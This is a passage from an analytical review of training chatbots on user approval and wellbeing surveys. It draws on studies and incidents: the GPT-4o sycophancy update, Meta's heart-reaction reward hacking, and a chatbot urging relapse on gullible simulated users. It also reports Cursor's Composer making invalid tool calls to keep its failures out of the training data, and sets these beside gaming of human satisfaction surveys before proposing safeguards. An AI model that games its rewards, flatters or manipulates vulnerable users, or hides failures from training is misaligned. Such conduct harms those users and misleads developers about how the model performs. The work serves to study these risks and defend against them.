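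The reasoning behind the first reply expressed concern for him. The chatbot wrote that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, that he needed the drug to keep his income, and that agreeing with him would keep him coming back to therapy. Almost all the harmful replies came with reasons of this kind, and the chatbot rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Yet when the researchers asked whether recommending substance use was ever excusable, the chatbot answered no.

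Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the chatbot justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's profile. They don't claim to know what caused the replies, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and they used an extreme prompt to elicit deeper and deeper motives. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that a developer can't confirm that a wellbeing-based reward is working by checking that the chatbot talks about the user's wellbeing when it explains itself.

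### What simulated users can show

One objection is that the researchers created simulated users who reward harm and then found that training produces harm. They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it would. Their argument requires only that a few real people reward bad advice, and the 2% result suggests that a few are enough. Testing this with real users would be costly and ethically doubtful, since it would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might tell people with addictions to relapse. The researchers also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

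The reply is stronger on how many such users there are than on how consistently they behave. Simulated users rate every response, and the gullible ones reliably reward harm, whereas real people seldom rate anything, and some gullible people would turn against a therapist who praised their drinking. With a weaker signal, a model might need far more data to learn the harmful behavior, or other rewards might outweigh it. The researchers also concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is the link between risky choices and better ratings. When they tried to reward results over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to show any additional harm, so the experiment gives little evidence about rewards that arrive weeks later. Overall, the study provides strong evidence of what training does with exploitable feedback but only weak evidence of how much such feedback a company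 would collect.

A related experiment used less extreme raters and found milder harm. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 varied people, who chose between two messages. The simplest method trained the models to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. Harmful content, such as disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the simplest method.

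El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Training on a simulated audience can therefore produce text that real people like better. The model's misrepresentation rate rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, far too little to explain the preference, so the result doesn't show that people liked being misled.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach models to convince real raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Williams and colleagues think this probably understates what would happen with users. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, but a user reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation.

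That seems right for personal advice but is less clear for code, because users can run it. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Developers can avoid this in ordinary RLHF by having someone else rate the answer, but they can't do so with a wellbeing survey, because only the user can report how she feels.

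### Meta's heart reactions

Meta trained chatbots on approval from real users and then tested them on real users. People who chat with Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose this signal, learned to predict it and used the prediction as a reward.

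They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to remain active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Thumbs up predicted this too, but less strongly. The analysis controlled for how much people had used the chatbot on their first day, but it can't show that the replies that earned hearts brought people back.

The researchers trained the predictor on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that it had enough of them to learn from. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. To see whether it could also compare whole chatbots, the team had it score the replies of ten earlier versions to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

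That figure is impressive for evaluation, but none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so it shows how well the measure worked before it became a target. The predictor was also known to be poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3 for all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. At each step, the model generated four replies and was trained, with a KL penalty, on the one that scored best on the relevant reward. The team tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

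| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies that contain "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain for the moderate version is uncertain. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, and the 95% interval for the increase is about 1% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may leave many hearts.

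The loss in helpfulness is easier to interpret as a comparison between replies. The helpfulness model learned from pairs, so a difference between two scores corresponds to a probability that raters prefer one reply. For the baseline against the aggressive version, this is

logistic(1.53 − 1.28) = logistic(0.25) ≈ 0.56

If the scores are well calibrated, raters would choose the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, and about 52% of the time against the moderate version. These losses are modest, but people gave more hearts to the less helpful chatbot.

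### Needless farewells

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training therefore made the chatbots say goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and again after each of the next few messages. In another case, a chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat.

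Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but it seems to have begun earlier. By their count, about 60% of the rise in "bye" had already happened in the moderate version. Both versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user said his day was going badly, one high-scoring reply added reassurance and a list of resources but left out the baseline's question about what was on his mind.

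The live test can't show whether users gave hearts because of the needless farewells. Many of the farewells that had received hearts probably came after good conversations, so the predictor may have scored farewells highly even though they didn't cause the hearts. The cheerful tone, the most visible change, could account for most of the real gain. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

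Messages without a heart were also scored as zero, so the predictor learned to tell messages with hearts from those without, and a useful reply counted as a failure if nobody reacted to it. A developer using a wellbeing survey can avoid this by choosing whom to ask and leaving out unanswered surveys, but that brings back the bias from people who don't reply.

The loss of follow-up questions carries over more directly to wellbeing surveys. A survey at the end of a chat would also reward a chatbot for ending warmly, but the man who wants to quit his job needs someone to ask how long his savings would last. A survey sent to a random sample of users a month later would reward farewells much less. Meta's trial has no evidence on whether the people who gave more hearts were better or worse off in their own lives.

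Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the problem, though they don't consider it solved. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They also warn that changes are hard to spot when users define what the reward favours, because the team can't say in advance what to look for. They found the farewells largely by reading replies.

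### A coding assistant that asked too many questions

The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, had the opposite problem with questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. The company can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

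Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made and didn't penalise it for code it didn't write, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Neither Cursor's reward nor Meta's measured whether a question would help. Meta's favoured endings and produced too few questions, while Cursor's produced too many because asking was safer than editing.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Some tasks require it to call a tool, such as one that reads a file, and the company originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never entered the training data. This is the closest real counterpart to a chatbot that ends a conversation before an unhappy user can fill in the survey. The company fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

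Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes gaming more likely but also easier to catch, because people with work to do won't put up with it. That is plausible for code, but they caught Composer's excess questions by monitoring how often it made edits, which doesn't depend on user approval. A developer who trains on wellbeing reports has no comparable measure for something like advice about a sister.

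### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's case involved far more people and a much less controlled change. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

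Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company initially thought each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. According to the investigation, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Both accounts identify the thumbs signal as a likely contributor, but neither reports a test that removed only that signal, so how much it contributed is unknown.

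There is better evidence on how the update passed review. OpenAI compared candidate versions in live tests with a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users preferred the replies from a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

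Some expert testers thought the updated model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and that employees set up a separate channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says it had to decide whether a few people's subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back a version with good metrics. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

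The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and some complained right away. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, the model said the idea had potential. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

Before the release, thumbs ratings, preferences and return visits had all given the same result. Flattery can raise all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Flattery might well have raised scores on a wellbeing question at the end of each chat too, since people who have just heard that their anger is justified tend to feel better about themselves. The case is therefore a fairly good guide to surveys of immediate wellbeing, including those a company uses only to choose between finished models.

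The episode is a weaker guide to delayed surveys. OpenAI first responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and asking users about a conversation three weeks later might have exposed some of the impulsive decisions. But less than a week passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. A survey with a three-week delay could have protected users from HH only if OpenAI had included it in the live test and waited for the answers before releasing the model.

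### What followed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' judgement even when the metrics looked good. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback but did not describe the change.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. At least some of the trouble began before the April update, so the thumbs signal in that update can't have caused all of it.

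GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

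A wellbeing survey could have put the company under similar pressure. People who miss a chatbot that always agreed with them may truthfully report that they feel less respected and less capable. Their answers would lower the average score whether they had lost a real comfort or a harmful influence. A developer who trained on that average would reward the model for becoming more agreeable again.

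## What happened when people were judged by satisfaction surveys

Hospitals, universities and car makers rewarded people for high satisfaction scores long before developers trained chatbots on approval. A doctor, teacher or salesperson can raise their score by providing a better service. They can also raise it by pleasing patients, students or customers in ways that don't help them, choosing who gets the survey, or coaching people on what to answer.

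### Hospitals and painkillers

American hospitals send a random sample of discharged patients a questionnaire called HCAHPS (the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems). According to *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction*, hospitals began using it voluntarily in 2006, and since 2012 the results have affected incentive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Hays (2015) says the survey results made up 30% of a hospital's total performance score in 2014.

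One question on the patient satisfaction survey used by US hospitals was "How often was your pain well controlled?" Many doctors thought this question encouraged hospitals to hand out opioids, and clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* described feeling that pressure. *Medical Economics* reported on a letter alleging that a doctor in South Carolina had prescribed hydromorphone, a powerful opioid, for a toothache because his satisfaction scores were low.

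In November 2016, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, removed the pain questions from the payment formula. It said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions affected prescribing, but that it wanted to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians might feel (CMS, 2016). From January 2018, the survey asked how often staff had talked to patients about their pain instead of how well staff had controlled it (U.S. Pain Foundation).

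Opioids don't seem to have been a good way to raise scores. The Hospitalist and Michigan OPEN's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores* reports no correlation between opioid prescribing after surgery and patients' pain scores at 47 Michigan hospitals. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries and found that patients with and without opioids gave their pain treatment the same median rating, 90 out of 100. But the opioid group spent more time in severe pain, so the drugs may have kept some ratings from falling. KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* mentions a study that found slightly higher scores with more prescribing, though the researchers said the difference could have had other causes.

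Doctors may still have prescribed opioids in the hope of better scores. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to provide discretionary services, such as advanced scans for acute back pain. A survey can distort doctors' decisions if they believe a treatment will raise their scores, even if it doesn't.

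It's also unclear how much the payments changed. Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) quotes the abstract of a study that used matched comparison groups to examine the pain questions. Bateman, who wrote about the study for an advocacy outlet, says the researchers concluded that no other measure in the formula had improved much and that dropping pain might weaken the programme.

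### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

Fenton and colleagues used a national survey of American households. Adults who had seen a doctor in the past year said how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect for what they said and spent enough time with them. They also rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers divided 51,946 people into four groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' use of health care the following year. They also tracked deaths among 36,428 of them for an average of 3.9 years.

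After adjustment for age, income, illness, earlier use of care and other factors, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Their death rate was 26% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). When the researchers excluded people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, the gap in death rates grew to 44%, which is some evidence against the explanation that very sick patients like their doctors more.

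Hays, a critic of the study, presents Xu and colleagues' reanalysis of the same data. A hazard ratio of 1.26 in the table means a 26% higher death rate. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least satisfied, all deaths (Fenton and colleagues) | 1.26 | 0.02 |
| The same, deaths that care couldn't have prevented | 1.26 | 0.03 |
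| The same, deaths that care might have prevented | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| Most satisfied in both years against least satisfied in both | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| Doctors "always" showed respect against any other answer | 1.05 | 0.44 |

Care might have prevented only 21% of the deaths, so the high p-value in the third row partly reflects small numbers. The stronger evidence against the original interpretation is that the link was just as strong for deaths that medicine couldn't have prevented. Doctors may spend more time with people who are dying, and the question about time spent was the only one of the five with a significant link to mortality.

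Other studies linked satisfaction to good care. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites one in which patients at hospitals with better ratings for inpatient care and discharge planning were less likely to return within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes another in which Medicare paid $2,698 less per major operation at highly rated hospitals, largely because patients needed less care afterwards. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that doctors whose patients received more useless care didn't get meaningfully better ratings. These results are correlations too, and good management may explain both a hospital's high ratings and its good care.

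The hospital survey therefore seems to have become a somewhat weaker measure at most. Critics worried that hospitals would raise their scores by pleasing patients, but the treatment that worried them most did little for the scores. The mortality study is also poor evidence about optimising for survey scores, because it used a research survey that didn't determine anyone's pay.

### Professors and later grades

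Researchers can check ratings of professors against how well their students do in harder courses later. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Everyone teaching introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and gives the same exam, and each professor marks one question for all the students, so generous marking can't explain why one professor's students do better.

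Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor affected students' marks in that course and in later courses that build on it. Students' ratings of professors had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on marks in the same course and −0.31 with the effect on later marks. The professor who ranked last for effect on later marks had the sixth-best ratings.

One possible explanation is that professors saw the exam in advance and some taught to it, but Carrell and West say they can only speculate. The differences in teaching were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 0.05 standard deviations.

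Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found the same pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which had also randomly assigned students to classes, in this case those who entered in 1998. Professors who were one standard deviation better at improving later grades got ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a professor from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. These figures come from a draft, but the version published in 2014 reports the same negative relationship.

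Students at Bocconi filled in the survey before the exam, so they weren't retaliating for a bad grade. But they gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which is a clear case of B, the part of a score that has nothing to do with the benefit.

Braga and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which learning takes effort. A student's grade and satisfaction are

grade = μ · h(e) + (1 − μ) · x

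satisfaction = grade − e² / (2η)

Here e is her effort, h(e) is what she gains from it, and η is her ability, which makes effort easier. A professor with μ = 1 teaches the subject, while one with μ = 0 only drills students for the exam, which gets them all the same grade, x, without effort.

Suppose h(e) = e and x = 0.6. With the demanding professor, a student with η = 1 is most satisfied when she chooses e = 1, which gives her a grade of 1 and a satisfaction of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the exam-driller, her grade is only 0.6, but her satisfaction is also 0.6, so she prefers the professor who taught her less. A student with η = 2 prefers the demanding professor, by 1 to 0.6. This fits another finding from Bocconi, that ratings were closer to actual teaching quality in classes with more high-ability students. The man who is thinking of quitting his job is in a similar position when a chatbot asks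 him to work out how long his savings would last.

*Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, by Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, bases the conclusion in its title partly on data from another university where students couldn't choose their instructors.

At the academy and at Bocconi, professors with higher ratings tended to produce less lasting learning, so a dean who promoted the best-rated professors would on average have promoted the wrong ones. The ratings did reflect how well students did in the course they were rating. Professors may have raised their ratings by pleasing students with a course that was easier to get through. But neither study compared teaching before and after ratings affected careers, so the popular professors may always have taught that way.

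### Begging for a ten

Car makers often pay dealers bonuses for high survey scores. Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don’t Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* (2015) quotes a salesperson who could lose $100 of a $150 commission because a customer rated the dealership's snacks 8 out of 10. In 2007, the car website TrueDelta polled about 1,700 new-car buyers on what the dealer had said about the survey. Ensing's *Let me help you with that* lists the answers, and buyers could choose more than one.

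| What the dealer did | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Asked to fix any problems instead of having them reported | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores without begging | 28% |
| Said that a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Asked to watch the buyer fill in the survey | 2% |
| Asked for the blank survey, to fill it in themselves | 2% |
| Offered a gift for one of these | 2% |

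Most of this is coaching, though Ensing, who worked for a firm that runs such surveys, points out that an offer to fix problems may just be good service. Dealers also choose who gets surveyed. WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys* quotes a manager who says some dealerships enter wrong addresses for unhappy customers so the survey never arrives. Ensing had also heard of dealerships that refused to sell cars to people who seemed likely to give bad scores.

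Some staff try to please customers by misleading them. In the Los Angeles Times article *Customer surveys have taken over the world* (2020), a former call-centre worker says her colleagues presented a rebate as a special favour when every caller got it. The article also describes research on an online labour market, where good ratings rose sharply when people knew their answers weren't confidential and could keep a worker from getting a future job.

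When almost everyone gives a 10, the average is a poor way to tell good dealers from bad ones, but specific complaints in the surveys can still be informative. The manager of a Honda dealership in Tennessee told the newspaper that customers kept complaining about the shuttle van that took them home while their cars were in for repair. He paid for Uber rides instead, and reported satisfaction went up.

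### How a chatbot differs from a salesperson

The Tennessee dealership pressed its customers hard and collected at least 300 surveys a month. Suppose a parting phrase raises scores by 0.05 standard deviations. A reliable test of that effect needs about 6,300 surveys from customers who heard the phrase and 6,300 from customers who didn't. At 300 a month, collecting them would take the dealership three and a half years. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had answered a survey each week, OpenAI would have collected that many in less than half an hour. With enough data, RL can reinforce behavior whose effect on scores is too small for any salesperson to notice, even though it doesn't run formal tests.

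Training also depends less on guesses about what raises scores. Doctors who prescribed opioids to improve their scores were probably wrong about what patients would reward. Training a chatbot on the same scores would have reinforced whatever raised them, and would have done little to encourage recommending opioids if that didn't.

Salespeople also differ in their scruples. More than half of the buyers in TrueDelta's poll reported no attempt to influence their answers. A chatbot usually has one policy for everyone, so a bad behaviour can reach all its users with the next update. A single policy also rules out the kind of comparison Carrell and West made, which needed many professors to show that students of the popular ones did worse later. A developer can restore the comparison by randomly assigning users to different versions, but finding a later result to compare is harder, because decisions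 such as quitting a job have no equivalent of a later exam.

A professor gives the same lecture to 20 students, and some will dislike whatever pleases the rest. A chatbot can tailor each reply to one person, so the chatbot trained on simulated users could target the 2% who were gullible.

The developer's main advantage is that it can record what the chatbot wrote. A car maker has to ask customers what the salesperson said, and Ensing reports that many dealerships object to such checks. A chatbot's developer can read the logs, then send the same messages to an older version and compare the replies. These checks would be much less likely to catch the kind of pleasing behavior that the professors' ratings rewarded. A transcript of the calculus professor who ranked last on students' later results might well show clear, friendly lessons that prepared them for the exam.

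## Safeguards and what each one prevents

Carrell and West could see the weakness of the popular calculus professors only because they had a second measure, students' later grades, that played no part in the ratings. Some safeguards for wellbeing surveys also add a second measure. Others limit how much the survey can change the chatbot, or try to get better answers. Most are proposals, and the existing experiments used simulated users, games or small groups of people.

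### Using surveys to choose what to optimise

The most cautious option is to keep survey answers out of the reward and use them to check whether some other signal should be part of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes mathematically how this could work on a platform that shows people posts or videos.

In their model, a user has a reflective side, whose judgement counts as her real preference, and an impulsive side. After each item, the reflective side still wants to continue with probability q. The item also hooks the impulsive side with probability p, and then she takes another one whether or not she wants it. An item is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards, and each one costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. This gives

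items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the part she can't stop. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, two changes to the platform can look identical to an outside observer.

| Version | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
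| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.93 | about 14 | about 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |

A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the last two rows. If it keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.83, where her utility falls to zero. Beyond that, she stops visiting.

A survey after each session can show whether changes that lengthen sessions also leave users more satisfied. If survey scores tend to fall, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest relying less on engagement. If they tend to rise, the platform can keep using its behavioural data, which are far more plentiful than survey answers. A chatbot developer could use the same test to decide whether to reward return visits.

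They also suggest checking whether longer sessions have higher scores within a single version, but this is easier to misread than a comparison between versions. In the third row, their formulas imply that utility rises with length once a session passes about nine items, even though the change to that version cut average utility from 5 to 1. A third idea is to ask people how much time they wanted to spend and subtract it from the time they spent, which gives an estimate of p. This would be a poor target for training, because someone who never visits spends no more time than they wanted to.

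The model has no supporting data, and it treats survey answers as noisy but honest estimates of utility. A chatbot that flatters people can raise both their engagement and their survey scores, and engagement would then pass the test.

Choosing which model to release by survey also optimises for survey results, but much more weakly than training on them. A choice among ten candidates can pass at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information from the survey to the released model, and a year of monthly releases can pass up to about 40 bits. A million rewards for single replies, each just "good" or "bad", can pass up to a million bits. But one choice is enough to select a flattering model if a candidate already flatters people, as OpenAI found when it released the version of GPT-4o that users preferred.

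### A survey that never enters training

An audit survey puts different questions to different people, whom the developer draws at random, and no reward or reward model ever uses the answers. It is useful because gaming one set of questions needn't affect another. The score that training raises is again S = W + B, wellbeing plus everything else that moves the answer. The audit score can be written as

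A = W + C

where C is whatever else moves the audit answers. If training increases B but not C, S rises and A stays flat. The warning sign is therefore a training score that rises while the audit score doesn't.

A developer has to define in advance what counts as the audit score failing to rise with the training score, because a small audit won't show a clear change even if the score has moved. One possible rule is to measure both changes in standard deviations and raise an alarm if the upper end of the 95% interval for the audit change is less than half the training change. If the training score has risen by 0.10 standard deviations and the audit score hasn't truly moved, about 6,300 audit answers for each version give an 80% chance of an alarm. One half is arbitrary, and a developer could choose a better fraction by measuring how far the audit score moves after an improvement that everyone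 agrees is real.

An audit can't detect anything that raises both the survey answers used as reward and the answers to the audit questions. A compliment may raise all of someone's answers for the next minute, and a false belief can raise them for months. The audit questions should therefore differ from the survey questions in kind as well as wording, for example by asking what people did instead of how they felt. Anderson and colleagues also list patterns that a system could look for in conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions.

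The average also hides harm to a minority. A random sample of 6,300 users would include about 126 members of a gullible 2%. If their scores fell by a full standard deviation, the overall average would fall by 0.02, about the size of the chance error. If the developer knew who they were, it could easily detect a drop that large from 126 answers for each version. Anderson and colleagues recommend comparing results across groups, especially which groups receive agreement, disagreement or a refusal.

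Audits also become less reliable with repeated use. Whenever a developer rejects a version because of its audit results and tries another, the developer is selecting for versions that pass the audit. Anderson and colleagues want providers to rerun the same evaluations after every major update, which makes the results comparable but also makes the audit lose reliability faster. Keeping some questions fixed and replacing the rest would be a reasonable compromise.

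No one has reported such an audit of a chatbot trained on wellbeing reports. In Meta's trial, which came fairly close, predicted helpfulness fell as hearts rose, but helpfulness was part of the reward.

### Optimising less

The developer can give the survey a small weight, raise the KL penalty or stop training early. All three limit how far the policy can exploit a mistake in the reward. They don't steer training toward honest ways of raising the score, so they also reduce useful changes.

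A small average KL divergence can also be misleading when the harm is concentrated in a few conversations. Suppose the starting model gives gullible users a harmful reply once in 1,000 times, and the trained model gives it every time. The divergence in those conversations is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If gullible users make up 2% of conversations and nothing else changes, the average is only 0.14, compared with about 1.8 from picking the best of 16 replies for everyone. A developer who monitored the average might conclude that the model had hardly changed.

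The penalty still works within each conversation if it is large enough. Suppose the harmful reply wins those users' approval and so gets a reward 0.5 higher than the alternatives. The optimal policy gives that reply about 96% of the time when β is 0.05, but about 1.2% of the time when β is 0.2. At the higher β, a rare, helpful reply with the same reward advantage would also appear only about 1.2% of the time.

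Early stopping needs a signal other than the reward. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward, because developers would normally pick it, and found that it was harmful. Harmful replies had appeared within a few rounds, so a developer who waited for the ratings to level off would have stopped much too late. The audit score could be a better signal, but if its answers take three weeks to arrive, the developer has to train in small steps and pause for three weeks after each.

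### Floors instead of averages

When a developer adds rewards together, a large enough gain in predicted wellbeing can pay for a loss of accuracy. A floor rules out that trade. The developer looks for the policy that maximises predicted wellbeing, subject to

accuracy of each reply ≥ 0.7

change in wellbeing for each group of users ≥ 0

In the earlier example of the man who wants to quit his job, the flattering reply that he had outgrown the place scored 0.4 for accuracy, and the question about his savings scored 0.9. The first condition requires each reply to score at least 0.7, so it excludes the flattering reply however much weight wellbeing has. If only the average had to reach 0.7, the chatbot could flatter him 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70.

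The limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement that Anderson and colleagues want would work similarly. But a minimum standard is only as reliable as the model that measures it, and the judge model that filtered the booking conversations missed the chatbot's subtler attempts to steer users.

The second condition protects minorities. It would reject an update that slightly helped 98% of users and badly harmed the rest, even if the mean rose. MaxMin-RLHF is an existing method with the same aim. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes it as learning several reward models for people with different preferences and optimising an egalitarian objective, so that the majority's preferences don't decide everything.

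However, a floor on survey scores would not protect the pharmacist who was thinking of stealing medicine, because she would be one of the most satisfied users. To protect people who rate harmful advice highly, a developer must base the floor on something other than their own reports. The groups must also be large. If the developer compares two versions in 50 groups, with 100 people per version in each, chance alone will make the worst-off group appear to have lost about 0.3 standard deviations.

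### Hiding who is rating

Training can teach a chatbot to treat gullible users differently only if the chatbot can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and would rate a harmful reply 5 and an honest one 2, while everyone else would rate the harmful reply 1 and the honest one 4.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the harmful reply | 1.08 |
| Gives everyone the honest reply | 3.96 |
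| Gives the harmful reply to gullible users only | 4.02 |

Being honest with everyone earns a chatbot the highest score unless it can tell the groups apart. Targeting then adds only 0.06 points, but reinforcement learning may still teach the chatbot to do it.

Removing profiles and memory makes it harder for a model to recognise what kind of user it is talking to, but doesn't prevent it, because people reveal themselves in what they write. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, two messages with faint hints were enough. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain cues trigger, though no attacker planted this one.

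Hiding profiles also has a drawback, since personal details slightly improved the follow-up scores in the UK advice trial. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model with a record of a user's values could be less likely to distort them. The woman who is angry with her sister might benefit from a chatbot with a record of how much she valued the relationship last month.

A developer could keep some of the benefit of user profiles by hiding them from the reward model but leaving them visible to the chatbot. The reward model would then predict the same score for a reply whatever the user's profile, so the survey reward wouldn't train the chatbot to flatter people whose profiles suggest they would like it. The chatbot could still use profiles to earn its other rewards, but it couldn't learn from the survey that beginners want longer explanations. No published study has tested this on chatbots,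 and it doesn't remove cues about users from their messages.

### Reflection before rating

People often have no settled opinion until a question makes them form one. Blair and colleagues tested whether a short dialogue would help, and their first study happened to be about respect. Twenty-one people watched an agent pick apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The procedure went as follows:

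1. The system showed each person a varied set of examples, and the person said what was respectful or disrespectful about each.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was using and suggested others.
3. The person explained why those features did or didn't matter, and could revise the earlier judgements.
4. The system asked about the example it was least sure of.
5. A language model read the whole dialogue and predicted the person's verdicts on new examples.

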